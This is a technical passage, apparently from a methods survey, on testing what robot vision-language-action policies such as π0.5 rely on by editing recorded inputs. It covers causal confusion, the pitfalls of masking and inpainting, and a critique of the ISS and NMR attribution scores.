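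*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example that can be adapted to the jar task. In the jar version, half the recorded episodes show a robot closing a jar in front of a blue wall, and half show it opening a drawer in front of a red one. One policy responds only to the instruction, and another only to the wall. The table gives the probability that each policy reaches for the jar.

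| Policy follows | Wall found blue | Wall found red | Wall set to blue | Wall set to red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Wall | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On the recordings as they stand, wall colour predicts the behaviour of both policies perfectly. When the tester sets the wall to blue in every frame and leaves the instructions as recorded, the first policy still reaches for the jar only in the half of the frames that ask for it. In general, for an input split into w and r,

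$$\mathbb{E}[a \mid do(w)] = \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[F(w, r)\right],$$

where r keeps the distribution it has in the recordings as a whole, not the one it has when the wall is w. The tester doesn't have to know why blue walls and jars went together. As Janzing and colleagues point out, the only causal knowledge required is that the inputs cause the output.

Zhang and colleagues also use this notation. They describe their tests as a move from $P(a \mid V)$ to $P(a \mid do(V := T(V)))$, where V is the image and T is the edit, and say that the do-operator stands for manipulating the data-generating process. An offline test manipulates only the last step of that process. The scene, the camera and the recording stay as they were, and the policy receives an edited copy of the image.

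### The effect that the test estimates

Averaged over the set of recorded states D, the test estimates

$$\Delta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{e}\left[F(T(x); e) - F(x; e)\right].$$

Changing a recorded input measures the immediate effect of the edited feature on the next action, averaged over the recorded states and the generation noise. For π0.5, the next action is a whole action chunk. Testers usually take the size of each change in action before averaging, because otherwise a wall that shifts the predicted gripper motion left in some frames and right in others would appear to have no effect.

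Changing a recorded input measures its effect on the policy's action, which can differ from its effect on task success. A policy whose gripper shifts by 2 millimetres on every frame may still close every jar, while one that responds to the wall only at the moment of the grasp may fail each time. A response to an input also doesn't show that the policy understood it. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered only the instruction on 10,000 recorded LIBERO steps. Both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 responded strongly when the instruction was empty or its directions were reversed, but comparatively little when it named an object that was not in the scene. Wulff and Cangelosi conclude that such a test can establish whether language influences the action, but not whether the policy interprets it correctly. Their measure, the policy's training loss against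 the demonstration, would also miss a switch between two actions that fit the demonstration equally badly.

### Why the trajectory has to stay fixed

Teacher forcing, a term that Zhang and colleagues take from a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser on training recurrent networks, removes one part of the difference that rollouts would show. Let $x_t$ be the state at step t of the unblurred rollout and $x'_t$ the state that the blurred rollout has reached by then. Leaving out the noise, the difference between the two actions is

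$$F(T(x'_t)) - F(x_t) = \left[F(T(x'_t)) - F(x'_t)\right] + \left[F(x'_t) - F(x_t)\right].$$

The first bracket is the immediate effect of the blur. The second is the effect of the robot reaching a different state because earlier frames were blurred. Teacher forcing makes $x'_t$ equal to $x_t$, so the second bracket is zero.

Suppose a gripper starts 10 centimetres from the lid, and at each step the policy moves it half the remaining distance. Blurring the wall makes each movement 1 centimetre too short.

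| Step | Distance and move, sharp wall | Distance and move, blurred rollout | Difference between rollouts | Difference on the recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm, moves 5 | 10 cm, moves 4 | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 2 | 5 cm, moves 2.5 | 6 cm, moves 2 | 0.5 cm | 1 cm |
| 3 | 2.5 cm, moves 1.25 | 4 cm, moves 1 | 0.25 cm | 1 cm |

By the third step, comparing the rollouts gives only a quarter of the true immediate effect, because the gripper is farther from the lid and the policy partly corrects for that. With a different policy, the second bracket could just as easily make the effect look larger than it is. The recording gives 1 centimetre at every step, but it does not show that the blurred gripper would come to rest 2 centimetres short of the lid.

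### A good fit for the wrong reason

Measuring action error on unaltered recordings is a simpler offline test, but it misses *causal confusion*, a fault in which a policy learns to act on something that accompanies the right action without being a reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from camera images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on.

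Suppose the driver brakes for 10 consecutive frames out of 100, and the light follows the brake by one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on the first braking frame and on the first frame after braking, so it agrees with the driver on 98 frames. When a network that follows this rule drives on the road, the light is off at the start, so the network never brakes and the light never comes on.

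Editing a recorded frame exposes the network's reliance on the light. If the tester darkens the light in a braking frame and leaves the pedestrian in the road, the network stops braking. Unedited held-out recordings do not expose this reliance, because the light also came on in those whenever the driver braked.

To produce the effect deliberately, de Haan and colleagues displayed the previous action as a small symbol on the screen of the video game Pong. A policy trained with the symbol had a lower error on held-out demonstrations than one trained without it, but scored worse when it played. They also reproduce driving results from Wang and colleagues, who trained otherwise identical networks with and without a record of the car's past positions:

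| | Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | Distance driven | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network that fitted the recordings better drove about half as far. Causal confusion would produce this pattern, but the table doesn't prove that the network was copying its past motion. Proving that would require editing the past positions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats such copying as a widespread form of causal confusion in policies that see several past frames. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same general symptom, low error on recordings and poor performance in closed loop.

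### Attention maps and probes

Researchers also look inside the policy for evidence of what it uses. Most VLAs use a transformer, a type of network that repeatedly replaces the contents of each image patch with a weighted mixture of other patches. An *attention map* displays these weights, but a large weight does not imply a large influence on the action. For example, if one layer gives the wall a weight of 0.9 and the lid 0.1, but the next layer multiplies the wall's contribution by zero, the action depends only on the lid. What an attention map shows also depends on which layer it comes from. The map that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison comes from the last block of π0.5's image encoder, before the image is combined with the instruction, so it shows how image patches mix with one another, not how they affect the action.

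A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact, such as the colour of the wall, from a network's internal activity. If it succeeds, the information is present. Zhang and colleagues object that the policy may still not use it, since an image encoder can pass the wall's colour to an action expert that doesn't use it. Removing the information is one way to test whether a network uses it. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a study of how vision-language models read diagrams, takes the internal states where probes succeed, replaces them with an uninformative average, and checks whether the answers get worse. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) sets a stricter standard for VLAs, counting a feature as a mechanism only if intervening on it changes behaviour in rollouts.

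Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such evidence by Pearl's three levels of causal question. A probe answers an associational question, such as whether an activity and a behaviour occur together. An intervention answers whether changing one changes the other under the conditions tested. A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence at one level does not support claims at the next. An offline test is an intervention, and it also answers the counterfactual question for the exact frame, noise and edit tested, because the computer calculates the policy's output both with and without the edit. It does not show what the policy would do on other frames or under other edits, or whether the wall is the only misleading cue the policy uses.

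### Causes in the policy and causes in the world

In the driving example, braking causes the light in the car to turn on, and the light in the input causes the network to output braking. Both relations are causal, but an offline test detects only the one inside the network. Janzing and colleagues make this distinction by restricting their analysis to a "technical input / output system" and setting aside the relations between features in the outside world.

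*Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) adds that a real object can affect a model's output even when the input that records it has no effect. Suppose a lamp stands in view of the robot's camera, and the policy ignores the lamp's pixels but uses the brightness of the lid. Blurring the lamp in the recording leaves the action unchanged, but switching off the real lamp changes the action because it darkens the lid. To predict the effect of switching off the lamp, a tester has to edit the lid in the recording as well, which requires knowing how the lamp lights it.

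Whether a policy *should* respond to a feature also depends on facts about the world. To test this for the brake light, de Haan and colleagues propose intervening on the expert by setting the light on or off and observing whether the driver brakes. Zhang and colleagues have no such test. They sort each image into the robot, the objects and surfaces that the task needs, and everything else, and describe any dependence on the last group as reliance on spurious correlations instead of "physical causality". Their intervention shows that the policy depends on something in that group, but their judgment that the dependence is spurious comes from how they sorted the image.

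## How the recorded input is altered

A tester might blur the wall in a recorded frame to learn whether the policy relies on the wall, but the test measures how the blur changes the policy's next action. How well that change indicates reliance on the wall depends on the edit. Much of the evidence on how edits go wrong comes from research on self-driving cars and image classifiers.

### Two precedents from driving

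Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, hid parts of recorded road scenes to find out what a steering network used. They trained the network on about 16 hours of video from cameras behind the windscreen. The network computed a steering command from the images, and its attention map showed which areas it weighted most. Kim and Canny sampled 500 points from this map, grouped neighbouring points into blobs, set every pixel in a blob to zero and ran the network again. If the steering prediction got no worse, they classed the blob as spurious. On the two datasets they give figures for, 62% and 58% of the blobs were spurious.

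The filter checks whether hiding a blob changes the action error, not whether it changes the action, so it can discard a blob that strongly influences the steering. For example, if hiding a blob swings the steering from two degrees too far left to two degrees too far right, the error stays the same and the filter discards the blob.

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *CausalAgents*, deleted whole road users instead of pixels. The models they tested predict a self-driving car's path from a map and a list of the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around it. To delete a cyclist, they marked the cyclist's entry in the list as invalid at every time step, so there was no hole in an image as there would be with deleted pixels. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as relevant if at least one of them thought it affected the car. On average, only 13% of the road users in a scene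 counted as relevant.

Each model proposes six paths, and its error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. Averaged over the models, deletion changed the error in a scene, up or down, by these amounts:

| Road users deleted | Average change in error |
|---|---|
| All relevant ones | 0.145 m |
| All irrelevant ones | 0.131 m |
| Irrelevant ones, as many as there are relevant ones | 0.051 m |
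| All stationary ones | 0.089 m |

Deleting every irrelevant road user changed a model's error by 25% to 38%. Most of this change does not show in the average error, because deletion often improved a prediction, which offset the predictions it made worse. For one model, MultiPath++, the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, while the error in a single scene changed by 0.141 metres on average.

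The third row of the table controls for the number of road users deleted. The first two rows look alike, but most scenes contain far more irrelevant road users than relevant ones. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted equal numbers of each, deleting the relevant ones had nearly three times the effect. However, the relevant road users were closer to the car as well as fewer.

### Hiding part of an image

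To hide a wall from a robot policy, a tester replaces the wall's pixels and leaves the rest of the image, the instruction, the joint readings and the generation noise unchanged. Comparing the policy's actions on the original and altered inputs shows whether the action depends on what the replacement removed, which varies with the pixels used to fill the area.

Filling the region with zeros usually turns it black. This removes both colour and texture but adds a sharp-edged black shape that a policy could treat as an object or an opening.

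Blurring adds less new content to the image, but it removes less information too. A blue wall is still blue after blurring, so a policy that recognises the jar-closing task by the wall's colour would pass the test. Blurring can reveal only a reliance on texture and fine detail.

A third filler is an average *embedding*, the list of numbers a transformer uses to represent an image patch. The tester replaces the wall's embeddings with the average embedding over the training data. Zhang and colleagues define the ISS this way, arguing that an average stays closer to valid inputs than zeros do, but their algorithm blurs pixels instead, and they do not compare the two methods.

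An average can also be atypical. If half the training walls are blue and half are red, the average is a purple that the policy has never seen. If the tester replaces the wall after the image encoder has mixed information between patches, the surrounding patches may still contain traces of the original wall.

It is unclear how strong the blur in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 paper was. They give a standard deviation of 0.25 both for the noise described below and for the Gaussian perturbation behind their blurred images. For noise, this figure is a change in brightness, but for a blur it would be a width. A blur 0.25 pixels wide would barely change the image, because each pixel would keep about 99.9% of its own value. They may have meant something else by the figure, and anyone repeating the test would need to know what it means.

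### Noise, texture, warping and patches

Zhang and colleagues also disturb the nuisance regions in four ways to check whether the ISS maps stay stable and whether they change along with the actions. These edits test whether the policy tolerates a strange-looking background, and a policy that ignores every ordinary wall could still react to one that looks grainy.

The *noise* alteration adds an independent random number to every pixel value, with a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and clips results outside the scale to 0 or 1. On a pure white wall, clipping removes the upward half of the noise, so the wall becomes about 10% darker as well as grainier.

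The *texture* edit adds four layers of noise, each smoother than the last and half as strong. At full strength, the combined noise has a standard deviation of 60 brightness levels out of 255, or about 0.24 on a 0-to-1 scale. This is close to the plain noise's 0.25, so the two edits differ mainly in pattern, with blotches instead of grain. The paper does not report the strength used in the experiments.

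*Warping* shifts pixels by smoothly varying random distances, up to 25 pixels at full strength. It changes only pixels inside the chosen region, but their new values can come from outside that region. A warped wall near the jar can therefore contain a displaced strip of the jar's edge, and the policy may respond to what looks like part of the target.

The *patches* edit divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid, keeps each cell with a probability of 0.3 and blurs the others, so about 70% of the grid is blurred at once. According to the main text, this edit applies to nuisance regions, but the formula in the appendix covers the whole image. If the experiments followed the formula, the blur also fell on the robot and the jar.

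### Removing or adding an object

To test whether a mug beside the jar distracts the policy, the tester can use an image-editing model to replace the mug with a plausible background, which is called *inpainting*, or to add a mug to a frame that had none. The tester keeps everything else as recorded and checks whether the policy's action changes.

Editing a mug into or out of an image is difficult because the mug affects more than the pixels it covers. If the edit removes the mug but leaves its shadow on the table, the policy's input contains a shadow without an object. If the editing model repaints the whole picture, it may also shift the rim of the jar by a pixel or two. Copying the original pixels back outside the edited area prevents this shift, but also restores any shadow or reflection there. An added mug needs the right size and lighting, and the arm must cover it wherever the arm is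 in front.

A recording made in a simulator can avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues replayed their episodes in RLBench to obtain exact outlines of the regions in every frame. In principle, a tester could use the same replay to render each frame again without the mug. The shadow would disappear too, and the test would still not carry out the policy's action.

### Changing the instruction

An instruction is easier to edit cleanly because it consists of separate words. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) replace the name of the object to pick up with that of another visible, reachable object, while keeping the scene, the robot's starting position, the kind of movement and the destination the same. They also try random nouns and unrelated sentences.

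One test altered the instruction and measured how much this changed the intermediate action prediction at each layer of the policy and each step of turning noise into an action. In all four policies tested, random sentences generally produced the largest changes, followed by the names of other visible objects and then the names of absent objects.

The size of such a change does not indicate its direction. When the same policies ran in simulation with an instruction that named another visible object, they still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, so the new word affected the computation but usually did not redirect the arm. To test whether a policy follows instructions, a tester should therefore measure whether the action moves towards the newly named object. The random sentence has a further problem because it removes the original request and is also unlike the instructions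 in the training data.

A tester can also blank out the instruction to see what the policy does from the image alone. This can show that the policy's output depends on having an instruction, but not that the policy distinguishes one instruction from another. *CofactVLA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same edit to correct a policy rather than test it. It runs π0.5 with and without the instruction, then strengthens the part of the motion that appears only with the instruction.

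### Changing joint readings, history and internal activity

To find out whether a policy tracks its arm from camera images or from joint sensors, a tester can add five degrees to one recorded joint reading and leave the images unchanged. If the action does not change, the policy did not need that reading at that moment. If the action does change, the policy may use the reading in normal operation, or it may be reacting to the mismatch between the reading and the images.

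If a policy reads its own past motion, the tester can replace the recorded history with one from another moment. For example, if the driving network from Wang and colleagues copied its past motion, a history of gentle left turns should make it steer left on a straight road. Luo and colleagues made the same kind of edit by swapping stored memory records.

Copying internal activations from one run into another, as in the MolmoBot experiment, leaves the policy's inputs unchanged and tests whether the policy uses the information in the copied activations. No real input may be able to produce the resulting mix of activations, so this edit also risks giving the network's later layers unfamiliar inputs.

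### When the edit causes the change

Training shapes a network's output on inputs like the training data, but on very different inputs the output can be almost anything. If the policy's action changes a lot after the tester blacks out the wall, the policy may have relied on the wall, or it may have reacted to the unfamiliar black rectangle. In the second case, the change is an artefact of the editing, which the tester has introduced while avoiding the simulator's artefacts.

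Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) show in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* how serious this can be in image classifiers. They blacked out small squares in photographs and tested ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on the results. Its answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photograph covered in black squares resembles a crossword, so the network was apparently classifying the mask. Its answers changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were blacked out first, and with a quarter of the image hidden, they were mostly unrelated to the subject.

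The bias also distorted maps of which regions matter. Jain and colleagues made such maps with LIME, which hides regions and records how the output changes. They repeated this with eight filler colours. For ResNet-50, maps made with different colours agreed little more than random maps would. Hiding the regions ranked highest by ResNet-50's own map changed the model's answers no faster than hiding random regions.

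*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) estimated how much of the loss in accuracy on altered images comes from the network's unfamiliarity with them. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of each image's pixels were replaced. The researchers then trained the same kind of network from scratch on images altered in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held enough information for most of the original accuracy, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

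*CausalAgents* has the same difficulty, even though its deletions leave no visible hole. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that some models had learned from accidental details, such as the number of cars in a distant car park, or used other vehicles to infer where the road ran. They also suggest that nearly empty scenes were rare in training. If so, part of the change is due to the scene being unfamiliar rather than to reliance on any particular road user.

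None of these experiments involved a robot policy, so they do not show how large the problem is for one. π0.5 might cope well with blurred patches, but Zhang and colleagues do not test that separately, and the action changes they report are not enough to determine whether it does.

### Ways to reduce the problem

Zhang and colleagues use average-value replacement in their theory. The evidence from pixels is discouraging, because accuracy still fell to 0.5% when Hooker and colleagues filled the hidden pixels with the average colour. Average embeddings may be less disruptive than average colours, but this needs separate testing.

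With a transformer, the tester can omit the patches altogether. Jain and colleagues did this with ViT-S, a small image transformer, dropping the hidden patches before the model processed the image. The model mostly kept its original answer even with large parts of the image missing, and when its answer changed, the new one was usually related to the picture. π0.5 also uses a transformer as its image encoder, so a similar edit should be possible. However, a robot policy may handle missing patches worse than an image classifier does, because it has to aim a gripper rather than name an object.

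Retraining on edited images, as Hooker and colleagues did in ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), makes the edits familiar to the model. This would be practical for a policy like this one, since Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs in about two hours on a single graphics card. But a policy trained with the wall hidden learns to do without it, so its success doesn't show whether the original policy used the wall.

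An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues illustrates the difference. Each data point has 16 numbers that share a random disturbance, and only four of them also carry the signal. A linear model fitted to all 16 uses the other twelve to help cancel the disturbance, so blanking those twelve makes its predictions worse. A model retrained without them still works using the remaining four.

Retraining can also introduce new cues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels.

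A model trained with random edits from the start does not have to be retrained for the test. When Roelofs and colleagues randomly dropped stationary road users during training, the change caused by deleting all irrelevant ones fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres in one version of MultiPath++. Each had only a one-in-ten chance of being dropped, so nearly empty scenes would still have been rare in training, and their unfamiliarity may account for some of the remaining 0.183 metres.

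Realistic replacement addresses the problem by making the edited image look like an ordinary one. *GANMEX* (2020) uses a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator, to produce realistic comparison images for explaining a classifier. Its explanations scored better under ROAR than those based on blank images. This result is for classifiers, and realism does not guarantee that only one thing has changed. For example, a convincing picture of the table without the mug may also have slightly different light on the lid.

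The tester can also compare several kinds of edit, since their side effects differ and real reliance should show up under more than one. Zhang and colleagues report the NMR, the share of the highest-scoring area that lies in nuisance regions, for one moment of the jar task under their four disturbances:

| Disturbance | Wrist camera | Front camera | Overhead camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
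| Texture | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Warping | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Patches | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

With the front camera, testing with texture alone would place a quarter of the important area in the background, and testing with warping alone would place more than half there. The wrist camera's values are low under all four edits. Agreement between edits doesn't prove a result, however, because they can share a side effect. For example, noise, texture and warping all create a visible boundary where the edited region ends.

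A *control edit* disturbs the image in the same way as the test edit but leaves the fact being tested unchanged. To test whether the policy uses the wall's colour, the tester uses an image editor to repaint a blue wall red, then uses the same editor to repaint the wall in the original image the same blue. If the red wall changes the gripper command by 12 millimetres and the repainted blue wall changes it by 1, the colour probably matters. If both change it by 10, the editing explains most of the change. The control can look imperfect as long as its flaws resemble those of the test edit.

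The tester has to be right that the control preserves the fact. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) questions whether this holds in *CausalAgents*. The labellers judged road users one at a time, but the test removed them in groups. The labellers also did not have to trace indirect influence, such as an elderly pedestrian who makes another pedestrian swerve into someone's way. In a simulated crowd, Rahimi and colleagues found that a walker often changed course once more than two supposedly irrelevant neighbours were removed. A forecasting model that changes its prediction after such a deletion may therefore be correct. They needed a simulator to detect these changes in course, because no recording shows what the walker would have done without those neighbours.

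### Views and moments that disagree

If a robot has three cameras, the same wall can appear in up to three views. If the tester blurs it only in the front view, the policy can still detect it in the overhead view, and a small change in the policy's action would wrongly suggest that the wall does not matter. Hooker and colleagues describe the same limitation for redundant inputs, where performance may not fall until every copy is removed.

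Editing only one view can also make the camera views contradict each other. If the tester removes the jar from the front view while the wrist camera still shows it under the gripper, no real scene matches the input. The action change then depends partly on which camera the policy relies on more. To avoid this, the tester has to find the same object in every view and edit it consistently. Even then, random textures chosen separately for each view would give the same wall a different pattern in each camera.

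The images also have to agree with the joint readings. Moving the arm in the images without changing the readings creates the same conflict as changing the readings alone. To change both, the tester would have to redraw the arm in every view, along with anything it covers or touches.

For a policy that remembers earlier frames, the tester has to decide how long the edit lasts. Blurring the wall in a single frame tests how the policy responds to a sudden blur. To test how it responds to a wall that was always blurred, the tester has to blur the wall in every frame. Roelofs and colleagues deleted road users at every time step, so none disappeared partway through. Kim and Canny measured the effect of masking frame by frame, so their network, which had a memory, might have retained information from frames in which the region was still visible.

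Editing every frame still leaves one mismatch between the images and the arm's movements, which were recorded in front of a sharp wall. If the blur would have changed the arm's path, the policy receives images of a blurred wall together with a history of movements it would not have made.

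## From action changes to a score: the ISS and the NMR

Blurring the wall in one frame produces a single number, the action change. Zhang and colleagues instead blur many random parts of the frame and combine the action changes into a heatmap of each region's Interventional Significance Score (ISS). The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) then reduces the heatmap to one number.

### From random masks to a heatmap

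The masking procedure comes from RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko published in 2018 to explain black-box models, meaning models a researcher can run without needing to look inside. The version in Zhang and colleagues' paper works as follows.

1. Draw N random masks. Each mask divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and keeps each cell with probability p, independently of the others. With their settings, N = 100 and p = 0.3, a mask hides about 34 of the 49 cells.
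2. Make a blurred copy of every frame.
3. Run the policy on an unaltered frame $V_t$ and store its action $a^*_t$.
4. For each mask $m_k$, build a mixed image that shows the original pixels where the mask is 1 and the blurred pixels where it is 0:

$$\tilde V_{t,k} = V_t \odot m_k + V_t^{\text{blur}} \odot (1 - m_k).$$

5. Run the policy on the mixed image and compute the squared action change, $\delta_k = \lVert \hat a_{t,k} - a^*_t \rVert^2$.
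6. Add $\delta_k$ to the running total of every region that the mask hid. The regions it kept receive nothing.
7. After the last mask, divide each total by N(1 − p), the number of masks expected to hide any one region. Here that number is 70.
8. Move forward s frames and repeat from step 3. Fill in the heatmaps for the skipped frames by linear interpolation.

If the masks that hid the jar's lid produced squared action changes adding up to 140, the lid would score 140/70 = 2.

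The grid is much coarser than the image, so each mask has to be enlarged. Zhang and colleagues use bilinear interpolation for their patches edit, which follows the same procedure. The interpolation smooths the boundaries between cells, so a pixel near a boundary can be, for example, 40% blurred, and it then receives 40% of $\delta_k$.

The policy has three cameras, and the algorithm does not specify whether they share a mask. A shared mask would give all three views the same heatmap, because the score depends only on which cells each mask hid. The published heatmaps highlight the arm in the front view and the gripper fingers and lid in the wrist view, which suggests separate masks. In that case, the method has to compute scores for 147 cells from 100 masks.

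Interpolation saves time but can miss a cue that matters only briefly. The paper does not give the value of s, but if it were 8, the algorithm would compute heatmaps for frames 1 and 9, and the heatmap for frame 3 would be three quarters of frame 1's plus one quarter of frame 9's. A cue that influenced the policy only on frames 4 to 6 would not show up in any of the heatmaps.

The printed formula also gives odd scores at the end of an episode. With 30 frames and s = 8, the last computed heatmap is for frame 25. The formula then interpolates towards frame 30, whose heatmap is still all zeros, so the scores fade to zero. This would not affect the NMR until frame 30, because every region's score shrinks by the same factor.

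### What the score estimates

Zhang and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible mask draws equals the quantity it is meant to estimate. The importance of this result depends on what that quantity is.

Let L(m) be the squared action change under mask m, and let $m_i = 0$ when the mask hides region i. One mask adds $(1 - m_i)L(m)$ to the total for region i. This is L(m) if the mask hides the region and zero otherwise, so its expected value is

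$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-m_i)L(m)\right] = P(m_i = 0)\,\mathbb{E}\left[L(m) \mid m_i = 0\right] = (1-p)\,\Psi_i.$$

Adding up N masks and dividing by N(1 − p) leaves

$$\Psi_i = \mathbb{E}\left[L(m) \mid m_i = 0\right].$$

This is the expected squared action change when the mask hides region i and hides every other region at random. It includes the effects of hiding those other regions, so it can be large even when region i has no effect.

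Suppose an image has only two regions, the lid and the wall. Each mask keeps each region with probability 0.3, and the action changes by 1 exactly when the mask hides the lid.

| Mask hides | Probability | Squared action change |
|---|---|---|
| Lid and wall | 0.49 | 1 |
| Lid only | 0.21 | 1 |
| Wall only | 0.21 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0 |

The lid scores (0.49 + 0.21)/0.7 = 1. The policy doesn't rely on the wall, but the wall still scores 0.49/0.7 = 0.7 because 70% of the masks that hide it also hide the lid.

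The average action change over all masks is 0.7. Subtracting it from both scores leaves 0.3 for the lid and 0 for the wall. This works in general, because

$$\Psi_i - \mathbb{E}[L] = p\left(\mathbb{E}[L \mid m_i = 0] - \mathbb{E}[L \mid m_i = 1]\right).$$

The right-hand side compares masks that hide the region with masks that keep it, so a region that makes no difference gives zero.

Zhang and colleagues omit the subtraction because taking the same number from every score cannot change the ranking. The lid does rank above the wall either way, but the subtraction changes their shares of the total. The wall accounts for 41% of the total before the subtraction (0.7 out of 1.7) and none of it afterwards. On a 7 × 7 grid with one cell that matters and 48 that don't, the 48 would account for 97% of the uncorrected total. Uncorrected scores are therefore safe for finding the most important regions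 but not for measuring how much of the total importance lies in the background.

The formal definition of the ISS describes a different test, which replaces one image patch at a time and leaves the rest of the input intact. The proof therefore establishes that the algorithm estimates $\Psi_i$ without bias, but $\Psi_i$ is not the quantity in the definition. In the two-region example, the test in the definition would give the lid 1 and the wall 0 without correction. Random masking has an advantage when the image contains the same cue twice. Suppose a coloured wall is visible on both sides of the robot, and the action changes by 1 only when both sides are hidden. Hiding one side at a time gives both a score of 0, while random masking gives each side 0.7, or 0.21 after subtracting the average of 0.49.

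A single heatmap also depends on which 100 masks the tester drew. Instead of dividing each region's total by 70, the tester could divide it by the number of masks that hid the region. Zhang and colleagues reject this because such ratios can be biased in small samples and tend to vary more. Neither objection seems to apply here, at least for masks that hide or keep whole cells. Every mask that hides region $i$ has an expected action change of $\Psi_i$, however many such masks there are, so their average is also unbiased. The average is undefined only if no mask hides the region, which has a probability of $0.3^{100}$.

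The fixed divisor gives noisier scores than the plain average. In the two-region example, every mask that hides the lid changes the action by 1, so the plain average is always exactly 1. The number of masks that hide the lid varies around 70 with a standard deviation of about 4.6, so dividing by 70 gives 0.93 if 65 masks hide it and 1.07 if 75 do. The printed algorithm draws its masks once and reuses them on every frame. If 79 of them hide a cell, that cell would score about 13% too high throughout the episode, and averaging over frames would not remove the error.

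### Why a squared difference

The definition of the ISS does not mention squared action changes. It uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If P is the distribution of the policy's actions on the original image and Q is the distribution on the altered one, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}\right],$$

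which is zero when the two distributions are the same. Computing this for a large network is difficult, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with the squared difference between actions. They justify the replacement by assuming that the policy's actions follow a Gaussian distribution with the same fixed variance σ² in every direction and no correlations, which is called a fixed isotropic Gaussian.

Under that assumption, P has mean $\mu_1$, Q has mean $\mu_2$, and the logarithm becomes

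$$\log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)} = \frac{\lVert a - \mu_2 \rVert^2 - \lVert a - \mu_1 \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For an action with d numbers drawn from P, the average of $\lVert a - \mu_1 \rVert^2$ is dσ², and the average of $\lVert a - \mu_2 \rVert^2$ is dσ² plus the squared distance between the means. The dσ² terms cancel, which leaves

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

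If a wrist angle has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, an edit that shifts its mean by 1 degree produces a KL divergence of 1/8, and a 2-degree shift produces 1/2. Since σ is fixed, ranking regions by squared difference gives the same order as ranking them by KL divergence.

The assumption of equal variances matters because a policy may be more certain about some parts of an action than others. Just before a grasp, for example, it may be sure of its joint angles but unsure when to close the gripper. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for a joint angle and 1 for the gripper command, a shift of 0.1 in each produces a divergence of 0.5 for the joint angle and 0.005 for the gripper command, although the squared difference is 0.01 for both. Zhang and colleagues argue that they can treat all directions alike because the action data are whitened, which gives every direction the same variance and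 removes correlations. But whitening equalises the variance only over the whole dataset, so once the policy has seen a particular frame, the remaining variance can still differ between directions.

The Gaussian assumption is a bigger problem for π0.5. It suits policies that output one best action by regression, but π0.5 uses flow matching, which can represent distributions of many shapes. In the simple case that Lee and colleagues derived, where the suitable actions are Gaussian, the argument still holds if the tester reuses the noise and the edit leaves the covariance unchanged. The noise then cancels, and the difference between two actions equals the difference between the two means. The argument fails when the policy has more than one good option.

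Suppose a bottle stands between the gripper and the jar. On the original frame, the policy passes the bottle 10 centimetres to the left or 10 centimetres to the right, with equal probability and a standard deviation of 1 centimetre around each route. The generation noise determines which route it takes. The table shows three possible effects of a mask. The last two columns show squared differences divided by 2σ², which is 2 here, to make the columns comparable.

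| Effect of the mask | KL divergence | Estimate from average actions | Estimate from individual actions, same noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes move 2 cm to the right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The policy heads straight for the bottle | 49.3 | 0 | 50 |
| Noise that led left now leads right, and vice versa | 0 | 0 | 200 |

When both routes shift together, all the measures agree. If the mask instead makes the policy head straight for the bottle, the average action stays at zero, because left and right already averaged to straight ahead. A tester who compared averages would find no effect, even though the mask makes the gripper hit the bottle.

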